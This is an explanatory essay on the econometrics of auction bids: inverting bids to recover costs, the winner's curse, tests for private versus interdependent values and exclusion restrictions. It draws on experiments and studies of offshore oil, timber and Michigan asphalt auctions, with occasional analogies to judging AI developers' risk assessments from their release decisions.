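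The table gives the average error in percentage points. For example, an error of 10 means the estimated share of values below a given amount was typically 10 points too high or too low.

| Assumption about bidders | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, same strategy | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Risk-neutral, different strategies | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Risk-averse | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Learning from past bids | 13.2 | 5.0 |
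| Random mistakes | 11.8 | 10.5 |

With three bidders, the basic formula did poorly. It implied that many students had values between $30 and $40, when nobody's value was above $30. With six bidders it did much better, probably because strong competition keeps margins small, which limits the error in estimating them.

The two models that dropped full rationality did worse than the best of the others. With six bidders, the random-mistakes model estimated the lowest value at about $8, when the true lowest value was zero. A student with a very low value has almost no chance of beating five rivals and loses almost nothing by bidding carelessly, so a wide range of values could explain the same low bid.

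The risk-aversion model had the smallest average errors, but it relied on a figure from earlier experiments, which had found risk aversion of about 0.5. When the researchers estimated each student's risk aversion from the bids, they got figures between 0.4 and 4.2 on the same scale. They called these results unreasonable and assumed 0.5 for everyone. An analyst of real auctions might have no such figure to borrow, and in 2003 Bajari and Hortaçsu said they would probably choose the risk-neutral model with different strategies. They had changed their emphasis by the time they published the study, and *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortaçsu, 2005) concluded that the risk-aversion model could produce reasonable estimates.

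Later evidence supports the published conclusion. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, ran a similar test on an experiment with Ohio State undergraduates, in which some bidders had an advantage over others. Assuming risk neutrality made the estimated values too high. When they allowed for risk aversion in more flexible ways, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated values from the true ones. The same mistake would make costs look too low in a procurement auction, and would make an AI developer look less worried than it is.

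These results are encouraging, but the experiments were easy cases. The experimenters made the values private, fixed the number of bidders and repeated the same auction many times, so the results show little about what happens when those assumptions fail. The stakes were also small.

The table has a more serious limitation for our purposes. It measures how well each model recovered the overall distribution of values, but someone studying an AI developer wants to know about one company. One student in the Houston experiment bid so aggressively that, even when Bajari and Hortaçsu allowed for different strategies, they estimated the student's values at about 1.2 times the true ones. They suggest that some students may have got a thrill from winning. If an AI company badly wanted to be first, the formula would make it look as though it saw little danger.

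### How many auctions it takes

The example with two bidders shows roughly how much data the method needs. Suppose an analyst estimates the density at 0.70 by counting the bids between 0.675 and 0.725, which should contain 10% of all bids. With 20 auctions there are 40 bids, so the analyst should expect four in that range but could easily find two or six. Two would imply a cost of 0.10 and six a cost of 0.50, even if the analyst had the correct value of G. With 1,000 auctions, the expected number is 200, give or take about 13, and the implied cost would usually be between 0.38 and 0.42.

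Studies of timber sales and highway contracts commonly use data from hundreds or thousands of auctions. Hortaçsu and Perrigne (2021), in *Empirical Perspectives on Auctions*, attribute much of the field's growth to the availability of data, which public agencies often must disclose. For example, about 42% of American forests are on public land, and the agencies in charge mostly sell the timber by auction.

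Sorting a large dataset into groups can quickly leave little data in each. For example, a thousand auctions split evenly among ten different numbers of bidders leave only a hundred for each number. Athey and Haile say that methods that assume no particular mathematical form can work well with a moderate amount of data, but allowing bidders to differ requires many bids from each one. The Houston experiment had about two dozen rounds per student, all under identical conditions. An analyst would need a similar record of comparable releases from each AI developer to treat them as different from one another.

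## Correcting for the winner's curse

Even with thousands of bids, the inversion formula gives a firm's own cost only if costs are private. If costs are interdependent, a bidder also has to consider what its rivals know, and one that doesn't may lose money by winning, a problem known as the *winner's curse*.

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described the winner's curse in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won every tract it bid on in one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted its researchers to prevent a repeat. The engineers argued that the whole industry had earned poor returns in the Gulf of Mexico, and that this could happen without bad geology because, even if the companies' estimates were right on average, "the highest bidder tends to be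 one who has overvalued the prize". *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their statement, supports it with a mathematical model and finds that it holds much more generally.

Suppose a tract is worth $50 million and each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within $12 million of that. Each company's estimate is right on average, but the highest of four estimates is on average $7.2 million too high, and the highest of seven is $9 million too high. (With n companies, the average error of the highest estimate is (n − 1)/(n + 1) times the largest possible error.) If every company bids $5 million less than its estimate to leave room for profit, the winner loses an average of $2.2 million when four companies bid and $4 million when seven do.

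A rational bidder avoids the winner's curse by working out before it bids what the tract would probably be worth if it won. If a company with an estimate of $60 million beats three rivals, its estimate was probably the highest of the four, and the tract is probably worth about $52.8 million. The company should subtract its profit from that figure to set its bid. With six rivals, it should start from $51 million. More competition is usually a reason to accept a smaller profit, but here it is also a reason for a company to trust its estimate less, so a sensible company can end up bidding lower when it has more rivals.

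Kagel and Levin (2001) point out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that some economists use "winner's curse" to mean the bad news that comes with winning, while others use it to mean the losses of bidders who ignore that news. Here it means the bad news, which applies to every winner, including those who allowed for it.

In a contract auction, the lowest bidder wins, and that bidder tends to be the one that underestimated the cost. Similarly, if AI developers have separate evidence about a shared hazard, the first to release a system may be the one whose tests happened to miss the danger.

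### Three costs behind one bid

Suppose two firms bid for a contract. Each has a signal drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The job would cost either firm the average of the two signals. In equilibrium, a firm with signal s bids (1 + s)/2, so a firm with a signal of 0.40 bids 0.70.

That firm could give three different answers to the question of what the job will cost:

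- Before it bids, it expects its rival's signal to be 0.50, so its own estimate of the cost is (0.40 + 0.50)/2 = 0.45.
- If it wins, its rival's signal must be above 0.40. Signals between 0.40 and 1 average 0.70, so the expected cost is (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.55.
- If its bid exactly ties with its rival's, the rival's signal must also be 0.40, and so is the expected cost.

The inversion formula gives the third of these, the pivotal expected cost. It again converts a bid of 0.70 to 0.40, even though the firm's own estimate is 0.45.

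The reason is that a small change in a bid affects who wins only when the rival's bid is almost the same. If the rival has bid 0.90, our firm wins with either 0.70 or 0.71, and if the rival has bid 0.55, it loses with either. As with private costs, the firm weighs the extra money from a higher price against the profit on the jobs it would lose by asking for more. It would lose those jobs to a rival with almost the same bid, whose signal is also about 0.40, so each job would have cost about 0.40. The calculation doesn't use the firm's estimate of 0.45 or the 0.55.

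Which of the three figures counts as the firm's private assessment depends on the question being asked. If someone asked the firm what it thought the job would cost, it would honestly answer 0.45. If the client asked what the job would cost given that this firm had won it, the answer would be 0.55. People outside an AI company probably care most about something like the second figure, because they bear the risk from systems that companies actually release. The bid, however, reveals the expected cost given a tie, which nobody would think to ask for.

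An analyst who knows that the cost is the average of the two signals can calculate the other two figures from 0.40. But suppose the firm's own signal counts for three-quarters of its cost and its rival's for one-quarter. The expected cost in a tie is still 0.40, so the firm still bids 0.70, but its own estimate is now 0.425 and its expected cost if it wins is 0.475. To calculate either figure from the expected cost in a tie, the analyst has to know how much each firm could learn from the other, and the bids in this example don't depend on that.

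### Why bids alone can't settle it

In the last section, two firms with private costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 also bid (1 + c)/2. A firm there that bids 0.70 estimates its own cost at 0.40, and winning doesn't change that estimate. The bids in that auction have exactly the same distribution as the bids here, so an analyst couldn't use them to tell which auction they came from, even with a million bids from each.

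The same equivalence holds for any auction with interdependent costs. If each firm's private cost in a second auction equals its counterpart's pivotal expected cost in the first, a small change in a bid brings the same gain and loss in both auctions, so the firms submit the same bids. *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* attributes the general result to Laffont and Vuong, who showed in 1996 that for any model with interdependent values there is a private-value model that produces identical bids. Their result holds whether signals are independent or high signals tend to occur together.

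If the other assumptions hold, bids identify the pivotal expected cost, but not whether costs are private or how close the pivotal expected cost is to the bidder's own estimate.

The two explanations also imply different profits for the bidders. With private costs, a firm that wins with a bid of 0.70 makes 0.30, because the job costs it 0.40. With the common cost, it expects to make only 0.15, because the job's expected cost is 0.55. An analyst who could see the actual costs afterwards could therefore tell which explanation was right. Analysts can also look at how bids change with the number of rivals, since more rivals should strengthen the curse.

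### Checking the bids against the oil

Athey and Haile discuss a study by Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) that had the data for the first kind of check. The study covers the American government's sales of drilling rights on tracts of seabed off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1970. Nobody had drilled in these areas, so the companies depended on seismic surveys, and none had much better information than the others. Companies bid on 1,260 tracts, and the average winning bid was $6.2 million in 1982 dollars.

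Because the government also records what each well produces, the economists could estimate what each tract had been worth. They took its output up to 1991, valued it at the oil and gas prices on the date of the sale, and subtracted drilling costs and the government's one-sixth royalty. They included only sales up to 1970 because prices had barely moved until then, so companies could reasonably have expected them to stay the same. After the oil shock of 1973, the value of a tract would have reflected price rises that no bidder had foreseen.

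The economists focused on the twelve firms and consortia that bid most often. For each tract, they counted how many of these seemed interested in the area, and split the tracts into those with up to six potential bidders and those with more. They counted potential bidders rather than actual ones because many companies that paid for a survey decided not to bid, and a sensible rival would have allowed for those companies too.

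Tracts that companies won with a bid of $1 million were worth less, on average, than all the tracts on which companies bid that amount. The difference was about $2 million where there were few potential bidders and about $5 million where there were many. But the winners still made money, and they made about as much where there were many potential bidders as where there were few. If they had ignored the winner's curse, their profits should have been much lower where it was stronger.

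The table compares the winners' average profit, measured from later production, with the profit the inversion formula would imply if values were private. Neither row deducts the cost of surveys and bid preparation.

| | Up to six potential bidders | More than six |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from production | $3.75 million | $3.65 million |
| Implied by private values | $19.0 million | $22.9 million |

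The second row is hard to believe. Surveying a tract and preparing a bid probably cost a company a few hundred thousand dollars, and most of the large companies bid on fewer than half of the tracts where they were potential bidders. If winners could expect to make about $20 million, it is hard to see why these companies didn't bid more often. The figures in the first row are imprecise (the standard error for the more competitive tracts is $2.9 million) but at least plausible as a return on the surveys.

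With production data, the economists could also test the formula directly. They estimated the average value of the tracts where a company's bid was about equal to its best rival's, and compared it with the pivotal expected value they got by inverting the bids. On the more competitive tracts, the two agreed for most bids between about $500,000 and $10 million. On the less competitive ones, higher bids implied more oil than the tracts turned out to hold, so the companies seem to have been too optimistic. The economists also tested a model in which companies knew their chances of winning but ignored the bad news in winning, and they rejected it for both groups of tracts.

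This is good evidence that experienced companies can allow for the curse, with a few qualifications. The economists think the tracts' value had both private and common elements, and that the common ones mattered more. They also warn that the lower value of the tracts a company won does not by itself rule out private values, because companies may have known things about a tract that don't appear in the records. The results also describe the companies as a group. Most of the large ones bid sensibly when the economists looked at them separately, but Texaco bid more than its tracts were worth on average, even without counting the bad news from winning, so someone who assumed it bid like the rest of the industry would have misread its bids.

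A similar check on AI developers would need a record of the harm done by many comparable systems. For rare disasters, such a record would be much less informative than the oil data. Once a company has drilled a tract, it has a good idea of what is there, but a system that has caused no disaster might have had a 1% or a 20% chance of causing one.

### Bidders who don't allow for it

Evidence from real auctions often has more than one explanation. In their survey, Kagel and Levin discuss Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), who found that winners in the early offshore sales lost money on average when there were seven or more bidders. These losses suggest that the companies failed to allow for the curse. But most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so the companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected and then faced more.

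Laboratory experiments remove some of this ambiguity because the experimenter knows the true value. *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) reports the best-known of them. The researchers drew the value of an item at random and gave each bidder a signal within a known distance of it. The bidders had all been in at least one similar experiment before. In groups of three or four, they made an average of $4.32 per auction, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $7.48. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of $0.54, when they could have made $4.82. They bid more aggressively in the larger groups, although they should have bid more cautiously.

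Beginners did much worse. In one set of experiments described in the survey, they lost an average of $2.57 per auction over their first nine auctions, and 40% of them went bankrupt. Eighty-two percent of the highest bids were above what the item was worth on average to someone with the highest signal.

Professional experience did little to protect bidders from the winner's curse. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, tested construction executives in auctions where the lowest bid won and the cost was uncertain. The executives suffered from the curse just as students did, and more bidders made it worse. Yet people like them bid for real contracts without going out of business. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* attributes this partly to industry arrangements that let contractors escape the consequences of bidding too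 low. The executives had also learned rules of thumb for familiar kinds of job, which did not help them in the laboratory. An AI developer deciding whether to release a new kind of system may be in a similar position to the executives in the laboratory, without familiar cases to guide it.

Hansen and Lott objected to the experimental results in 1991, arguing that bidders could not lose more than the cash the experimenters had given them, so bidding too much may have been a rational gamble. Limited liability has the same effect on a company's owners. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all of their bidders had enough cash that the gamble would not have paid. Lind and Plott then got similar results after nearly eliminating the risk of bankruptcy.

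Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999), in a comment that shares the original paper's title, *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, later noted that Kagel and Levin had not reported significance tests for the curse. They ran three kinds of test and found no general sign of a significant curse in either small or large groups, although there was limited evidence of one in the large groups. This weakens the claim that experienced bidders routinely lose money, but it doesn't show that they correct fully for the curse, since even the small groups earned far less than they would have in equilibrium.

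Another result from the 1986 experiments suggests a way to tell whether bidders are correcting for the curse. In some auctions, the researchers announced the lowest signal to everyone. If bidders have allowed for the curse, this should raise the price, because most of them learn that the item is worth more than they had feared. If they haven't, the announcement should make the most optimistic bidder less optimistic and may lower the price. In the large groups, the announcement lowered the seller's revenue by $1.79 per auction, whereas Kagel and Levin had predicted a rise of $1.78. Cox and colleagues showed that this prediction came from a strategy that was not an equilibrium. Kagel and Levin now accept this but say that the right calculation predicts an even larger rise.

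Bidders with a lot of practice rarely overpay badly, although they still earn less than they could. They learn by seeing the true value and everyone's bids after each auction, but few real markets provide such quick feedback. The learning also seems tied to the setting, since people who had adjusted to three or four bidders overpaid when there were six or seven.

Organisations can also undo the correction. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that when its bidding department began to reduce bids relative to the geologists' estimates, the company started to win very few tracts. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates. Similarly, if an AI company's leaders began to treat reassuring test results with more suspicion, staff who wanted to launch could respond by producing even more reassuring results.

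### Misreading the correction

An analyst who infers a firm's signal from its bid has to decide whether the firm allowed for the winner's curse, and the effect of a mistake depends on the number of bidders. For a firm with a signal of 0.40, the table compares the two-bidder example with one in which five firms bid and the cost is the average of all five signals. The last row assumes that all the firms ignore the curse and bid as though their own estimates were private costs.

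| | Two bidders | Five bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own estimate | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Expected cost in a tie for lowest bid | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Expected cost if it wins | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Bid if all allow for the curse | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Bid if all ignore it | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With five bidders, firms that ignore the curse do badly. Our firm bids 0.50 for a job that will cost 0.64 on average if it wins. With two bidders, the tie is mildly good news because the rival's signal is 0.40, when the firm had expected 0.50. With five, a tie for the lowest bid also means that the other three rivals had higher signals, and this bad news outweighs the good.

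Suppose first that the five firms allow for the winner's curse but the analyst thinks they don't. The analyst inverts the bid of 0.66 and takes the result, 0.58, for the firm's own estimate. The firm's actual estimate is 0.48, so it looks more pessimistic than it is. If an AI developer held back because it worried about what its rivals might know, an outsider who made this mistake would conclude that the developer's own tests had gone badly.

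Now suppose that the firms ignore the curse but the analyst thinks they have allowed for it. Inverting the bid of 0.50 gives 0.48, which is the firm's own estimate of the cost. But the analyst assumes that this figure already includes bad news about the rivals' signals. Removing the supposed bad news leaves a signal of about 0.26 and an own estimate of 0.45, so the firm looks more optimistic than it is. That error is small, but the analyst also wrongly believes that the firm has allowed for the curse. The firm expects the job to cost 0.48 if it wins, when the average cost in that case is 0.64. If an AI developer made the same mistake, outsiders would believe it had already considered the possibility that its tests were unusually reassuring, when it had not.

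With two bidders and the same signal, both errors go the other way. If the developer's own estimate is 0.45, an analyst who overlooks the correction infers 0.40, and one who assumes a correction the developer didn't make infers 0.475. The analyst therefore can't fix the problem by always adjusting the inferred risk in the same direction.

Most people in the experiments probably fall between the two extremes. Kagel and Levin suggest that bidders make part of the correction, which would explain why they can lose money and still bid more like rational players than like completely naive ones. Eyster and Rabin have built a formal model of such partial correction. In the five-bidder example, firms that made half the correction would submit bids that inverted to 0.53, halfway between 0.48 and 0.58. An analyst who didn't know how much the firms had corrected could conclude only that this firm's own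 estimate was between about 0.47 and 0.53. Even that range depends on knowing exactly how the firms' signals combine to determine the cost.

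## Exclusion restrictions and what they separate

As the last section showed, an analyst can't tell from bids alone whether costs are private or interdependent. The analyst also needs something that changes the competition a firm faces without changing the job or what the firm knows about it. If the firm's pivotal expected cost then changes, its rivals' information must matter to it. The same evidence would help separate an AI developer's caution about its own test results from its caution about what its rivals may have found.

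The assumption that a variable changes only the competition is an *exclusion restriction*. Data can sometimes contradict such an assumption but rarely prove it, so the analyst also has to defend it with knowledge of the industry.

### One rival or two

Suppose the cost of a job is the average of three firms' signals, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Sometimes all three firms bid. At other times the third firm cannot bid for a reason unrelated to costs, such as a rota. Its signal still affects the cost, but the other two learn nothing from its absence, so they expect its signal to be 0.50.

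Now take a firm with a signal of 0.40 whose bid ties for the lowest:

- With one rival, the rival's signal must also be 0.40, so the pivotal expected cost is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.50)/3 = 0.433.
- With two rivals, one has a signal of 0.40 and the other's must be higher, which makes it 0.70 on average. The pivotal expected cost is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.70)/3 = 0.50.

If costs were private, the figure would be 0.40 in both cases.

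| | One rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependent costs: bid | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| Interdependent costs: result of inversion | 0.433 | 0.50 |
| Private costs: bid | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Private costs: result of inversion | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Checking whether bids rise or fall is enough here, but in general the analyst needs the inversion. *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values at First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Haile, Hong and Shum, 2003) cites a proof by Pinkse and Tan that bids can move in either direction whether or not the bidders' values are private. In one of the paper's own examples, an item is worth half the bidder's own signal plus half the average of its rivals' signals. When a second rival joins, the pivotal expected value falls by 12.5%, yet the bidder offers about 17% more because the effect of extra competition outweighs the fall in expected value. The inversion formula removes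 the effect of competition, so the analyst can see how the expected value changed.

### A test on timber sales

Haile and colleagues built a test on this idea. They proved that if bidders are alike and their number varies for unrelated reasons, then as the number of bidders rises, the pivotal expected value stays the same under private values and falls at every signal under interdependent ones. They infer these values from the bids separately for auctions with two bidders, three bidders and so on, then check whether the values fall. One version of the test compares averages and another compares whole distributions. Unlike the study of offshore oil, neither requires a record of what the item turned out to be worth.

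They tried the second version on simulated data with 200 auctions for each number of bidders. At the 5% significance level, it wrongly rejected private values in at most 2% of the simulations and detected interdependent values in 44% to 92%.

The researchers then applied both versions to two kinds of timber auction that the US Forest Service held between 1982 and 1990. In the 243 "scaled" sales, the winner paid a price per unit for the timber it cut. In the 191 "lump-sum" sales, the winner paid a fixed amount however much timber there was, so bidders had to estimate the volume and often sent their own surveyors. The researchers therefore expected more evidence of interdependent values in the lump-sum sales.

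The first tests assumed that the number of bidders was unrelated to the quality of the timber. At the 10% level, one of the ten tests on scaled sales rejected private values, as did two of the ten on lump-sum sales. One rejection in ten would be unsurprising even if values were private.

However, good timber probably attracts more bidders. If bidders can see that a tract is good but the records don't show it, the inferred values will tend to rise with the number of bidders, which can hide the winner's curse. The researchers therefore predicted the number of bidders from the number of sawmills and logging firms in the surrounding counties. Their exclusion restriction is that nearby mills bring in more bidders but are unrelated to the value of a particular tract or what anyone knows about it. This is debatable, since a nearby mill also shortens the haul, which might make the timber worth more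 to the mill's owner.

For the scaled sales, one of ten tests again rejected private values. For the lump-sum sales, three of ten now did so at the 5% level. The evidence against private values was strongest in sales with two to four bidders. In those sales, the average inferred value fell from about $35 per thousand board feet where the researchers predicted the fewest bidders to about $24 where they predicted the most. But when they added the sales with five bidders, neither version of the test rejected private values.

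The researchers call these results mixed and suggest that the Forest Service's own surveys, which it gave to all bidders, may have left little for a company to learn from its rivals. The effect may also have been too small to detect. For any given number of bidders, there were at most 63 sales of either kind, far fewer than the 200 in the simulations.

### Moving one rival at a time

Somaini (2020), in *Identification in Auction Models with Interdependent Costs*, uses variables that make a particular rival stronger or weaker, which varies competition more finely than adding a rival does. These variables are *cost shifters*, observed variables that change one firm's cost but not its rivals' costs or anyone's signal. Somaini's example is the distance from a firm's plant to the site.

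He proved that if the shifters vary enough, the bids identify the distribution of the firms' signals and each firm's *full-information cost*, which is the cost it would expect if it knew everyone's signal. Firms can differ from one another and their signals can be related, but they must be risk-neutral. The proof rests on four further assumptions, which he sets out in Somaini (2015), a working paper with the same title:

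1. One number sums up each firm's private information. This rules out a firm that knows one thing about its own equipment and another about the rental market that all the firms use.
2. The distribution of signals doesn't depend on the shifters. A firm is no more likely to have bad news about a job because its plant is far away.
3. A shifter affects only its owner's full-information cost. If firm B's plant were further away, B would bid differently, but the job would cost firm A the same for any given signals.
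4. Firms always play the same equilibrium when the shifters are the same, and a firm with a higher signal submits a higher bid.

The proof for two firms is easiest to follow in a second-price auction, where the lower bidder wins and is paid what the other firm bid. A firm can't raise its payment by bidding more, so it bids its pivotal expected cost with no added margin.

Suppose A's cost is three-quarters of its own signal plus one-quarter of B's, plus a cost for distance, and B's cost has the same form. In the last section, an analyst couldn't distinguish this weighting from an equal one. Now suppose B's distance varies while A's stays the same. The table shows what happens when A's signal is 0.40. It omits A's distance cost because that never changes.

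| B's distance cost compared with A's | A's bid | B's signal if they tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 lower | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Equal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 higher | 0.35 | 0.20 |

A tie is worse news for A when B is close to the site, because B can then match A's price even with a fairly bad signal. If B is far away, it needs a good signal to match that price.

The analyst can't see the signals but needs only their ranks. Signals have no natural units, so the analyst can define a signal of 0.40 as one higher than 40% of the signals the firm might receive. Since higher signals lead to higher bids, A's bid at that signal is the 40th percentile of its bids in auctions with the same distances. In the first row, this bid is 0.45. If 60% of B's bids in the same auctions are at or below 0.45, B's signal must be 0.60 when it bids that amount. The analyst can therefore infer that the job costs A 0.45 when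 A's signal is 0.40 and B's is 0.60.

Across the rows, A's cost rises by 0.05 each time B's signal rises by 0.20, so B's signal has a weight of one-quarter. If A's costs were private, its bid would be the same in every row.

In symbols, let x₁ and x₂ be the two distances, and let H₁(b) and H₂(b) be the shares of A's and B's bids at or below b when the distances are x₁ and x₂. If c₁ is A's full-information cost, then

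b = c₁(H₁(b), H₂(b), x₁).

Under the third assumption, B's distance, x₂, affects the right-hand side only by changing which signals go with the bid. Without that assumption, the analyst couldn't tell whether A bid more because a tie was worse news or because the job itself had become more expensive.

In a first-price auction, the analyst begins by subtracting A's margin with the inversion formula, and the rest of the argument is the same.

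With three firms, A might tie with either B or C. We can infer only a weighted average of A's expected costs in these two cases from a single bid, which gives one equation with two unknowns. Varying B's and C's distances separately gives more equations. Somaini combines the costs from a series of ties until they cover every pair of rival signals against which A would win. This gives A's expected cost if it wins, and how that expected cost changes with the range of rival signals gives A's cost for each pair. The method needs a separate shifter for every rival.

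The analyst can then calculate all three figures from the last section: a firm's own estimate, its expected cost in a tie and its expected cost if it wins. But the result covers only expected costs, so even with ideal cost shifters, the analyst could not separate the probability of harm from its size.

### Asphalt in Michigan

Somaini applied his method to highway contracts in Michigan. Asphalt leaves the plant hot, and crews can't compact it properly once it cools below about 79°C. A long drive therefore adds to the cost of paving as well as transport, because crews may need extra equipment to deal with cold patches.

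*Spatial Competition and Interdependent Costs in Highway Procurement* (Somaini 2011, an early draft) describes a puzzle in the bids. Firms bid lower for jobs near their own plants, so their rivals should expect tougher competition there and usually cut their margins. Yet four of the five largest firms bid no lower when a job was close to their main rivals' plants. The winner's curse could explain this, since beating a rival near its own plant is an especially strong sign that the winner underestimated the job's cost. Correlated private costs or collusion could also explain it, but Somaini set collusion aside because nobody had brought charges of it in this market.

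The 2015 working paper estimates the firms' costs from 1,925 auctions held between 2001 and 2010. Three firms bid in a typical auction. The median bidder was 38 km from the site, and the median winner was 22 km away. The table gives the results for the firm that bid most often, in percentage points of the state engineer's cost estimate.

| Change | Effect on the firm's cost |
|---|---|
| Site 50–100 km away instead of within 10 km | +15.7 |
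| Own signal one standard deviation higher | +10 |
| A rival's signal one standard deviation higher | +4 on average, +7 at most |

Somaini rejected the hypothesis of private costs for this firm and for the second most frequent bidder, but not for the third, whose costs seemed to depend very little on its rivals' signals. An analyst who assumed that all firms in this market were alike would therefore have been wrong about some of them.

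These figures come from a working paper and changed between drafts. The 2011 draft used 3,851 auctions and rejected the hypothesis of private costs for six of the ten largest firms. It estimated that if a signal raised one firm's expected cost by $1,000, learning that signal would raise a rival's expected cost by $70 to $250. The two sets of estimates measure slightly different things, but they suggest we can be more confident that some costs were interdependent than about how strong the interdependence was.

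The application also needs more assumptions than the theorem. Somaini estimated the costs of 19 firms and treated the remaining firms as a twentieth, and no realistic dataset could show how one firm's cost depends on 19 other signals without restricting the form of that relationship. He assumed that the signals follow a bell curve after rescaling and that their effects are additive. He also inferred the relative importance of each rival's signal from how the firms' bids move together. The variation in distance therefore determines only one number for each firm, which is how strongly its costs depend on all its rivals' signals taken together.

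He used the estimates to simulate what would happen if the state invited seven firms to bid instead of two. The price fell by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 if costs had been private and independent. The strongest firm raised its bid when it faced more rivals, but the state still paid less because it could choose the lowest of more bids.

### Risk and hidden differences

Exclusion restrictions can also reveal bidders' attitudes to risk, which bids alone don't reveal. Somaini credits this result to a 2009 paper by Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong. Suppose costs are private and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each firm values a profit by its square root, so that a sure $1 million is as good as an even chance of $4 million. A firm with a cost of 0.40 bids 0.60 against one rival and 0.52 against two. The risk-neutral formula gives margins of 0.40 and 0.24, which imply costs of 0.20 and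 0.28, although the firm's cost is 0.40 in both cases.

A private cost can't depend on the number of rivals, so the formula must be wrong. Suppose the true margin is some fixed fraction r of the formula's margin. The two costs are equal if

0.60 − 0.40r = 0.52 − 0.24r,

which gives r = 0.5 and the correct cost of 0.40.

This result also exposes a weakness in the tests for interdependent costs. An analyst who assumed risk neutrality would see the inferred cost rise from 0.20 to 0.28 as competition increased, and would probably attribute the rise to the winner's curse. Haile and colleagues and Somaini all assume that bidders are risk-neutral. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong's method can correct for risk aversion in this example only because costs are private. The analyst therefore has to make an assumption about either risk aversion or cost interdependence to learn about the other.

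Another difficulty is that bidders often know things about a job that don't appear in the records. Haile and colleagues describe Elena Krasnokutskaya's 2011 method for cases where the hidden fact raises or lowers every firm's cost in the same proportion. If a rocky site makes everything 50% more expensive, bids of 0.70 and 0.80 become 1.05 and 1.20, but their ratio stays the same. Differences between bids in the same auction therefore reflect the firms' own costs, and the movement they share reflects the site. Statisticians use the same idea to separate a true quantity from measurement error when they have two readings of it. But the method assumes that costs are private and that the firm-specific parts of those costs are independent. If bids moved together because the firms had similar information, the analyst would wrongly attribute this to the site.

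Hidden facts can also affect who bids. In the timber study, the researchers assumed that the number of bidders depended only on the nearby mills and on how attractive the tract looked to people who had seen it. If a tract drew more bidders than expected from the nearby mills, the bidders must have seen something good. Tracts that matched in both predicted and actual number of bidders therefore had the same hidden appeal, and the researchers could infer the bidders' values from their bids within each such group. They then pooled the tracts with the same predicted number and checked how the inferred values changed as that number rose. But chance can also affect the number of bidders. If a company didn't bid because its crews were busy that month, a good tract would look mediocre. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna have since proposed another test of private against common values.

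Firms may also decide whether to bid after seeing their signals, which economists call *selective entry*, and these decisions can be informative. If the client in the three-signal example won't pay more than 0.60, a firm will bid only if the job would be worth doing for 0.60 even when all its rivals have higher signals. With interdependent costs, it bids if its signal is below 0.53 with one potential rival, or below 0.40 with two, so 53% of firms bid in the first case and 40% in the second. With private costs, 60% bid in both. An analyst who knew how many firms could have bid could therefore use the share that did to tell interdependent costs from private ones. This doesn't work if preparing a bid is expensive, because extra rivals then discourage firms from bidding even when costs are private. In that case, the analyst has to go back to comparing the inferred costs.

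### How a restriction can fail

A cost shifter may also affect a firm's information. *Nonparametric identification of an interdependent value model with buyer covariates from first-price auction bids* (Gimenes and Guerre, 2019) points out that a short distance to the site could indicate better information as well as lower costs. A firm with a plant next to the site may know that the ground floods every spring. Its rivals would then have reason to give its signal more weight on jobs near its plant, which violates Somaini's third assumption.

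Gimenes and Guerre instead treat the observed variables as part of the signals. For example, a firm's experience might determine how much its private findings count. Their model is also identified under a testable condition, but it requires the observed variables to affect the item's value only through the signals. An analyst who doesn't know whether distance changes costs, information or both can't safely use either approach.

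Somaini's second assumption is testable. Because signals are percentiles, the relationship between different firms' percentiles should be the same at all distances. If two firms tend to submit high bids on the same jobs only when both are nearby, the assumption is wrong. Somaini shows that it is then enough for the assumption to hold within groups of auctions, such as urban and rural ones, as long as distances vary enough within the groups. But passing this test doesn't establish the third assumption, since a nearby firm's signal could be more useful to its rivals without changing how the percentiles are related.

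A second kind of failure occurs when competition depends on something the analyst can't see. Suppose there is no rota in the three-signal example, and each of the three firms stays away whenever its own signal is above 0.70. The firms that bid know this rule and how many rivals they face. With one rival, the absent firm's signal averages 0.85, so the pivotal expected cost is 0.55. With two rivals, the one that doesn't tie has a signal between 0.40 and 0.70, so the pivotal expected cost is 0.45. The test relies on the inferred cost rising with competition when costs are interdependent, but here it falls, even though the costs are as interdependent as before.

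Where firms locate can also depend on hidden conditions. Somaini worried that asphalt plants might cluster in places where work is expensive, such as busy towns. Firms would then bid more near their rivals' plants because the jobs there cost more. He sorted the projects into ten groups by the density of roads around them and allowed for differences between the groups. This helps only with the conditions that road density captures, and we can't tell from the bids whether others remain.

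Sometimes the restriction is sound but the variation is too small to be useful. In Haile and colleagues' example with half-and-half weighting, adding a second rival lowers the pivotal expected value by 12.5%, but adding a fourth lowers it by only another 2.5%. Auctions with many bidders also tend to be rare. An analyst can at least check for this problem by using the bids to see which of the rivals' signals the shifters can reach.

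Checking that the bidders are in equilibrium is harder. Haile and colleagues confirmed that the inferred values mostly rose with the bids, as they should. But they noted that this check can't detect every violation of their assumptions, which rule out collusion and any influence from other auctions.

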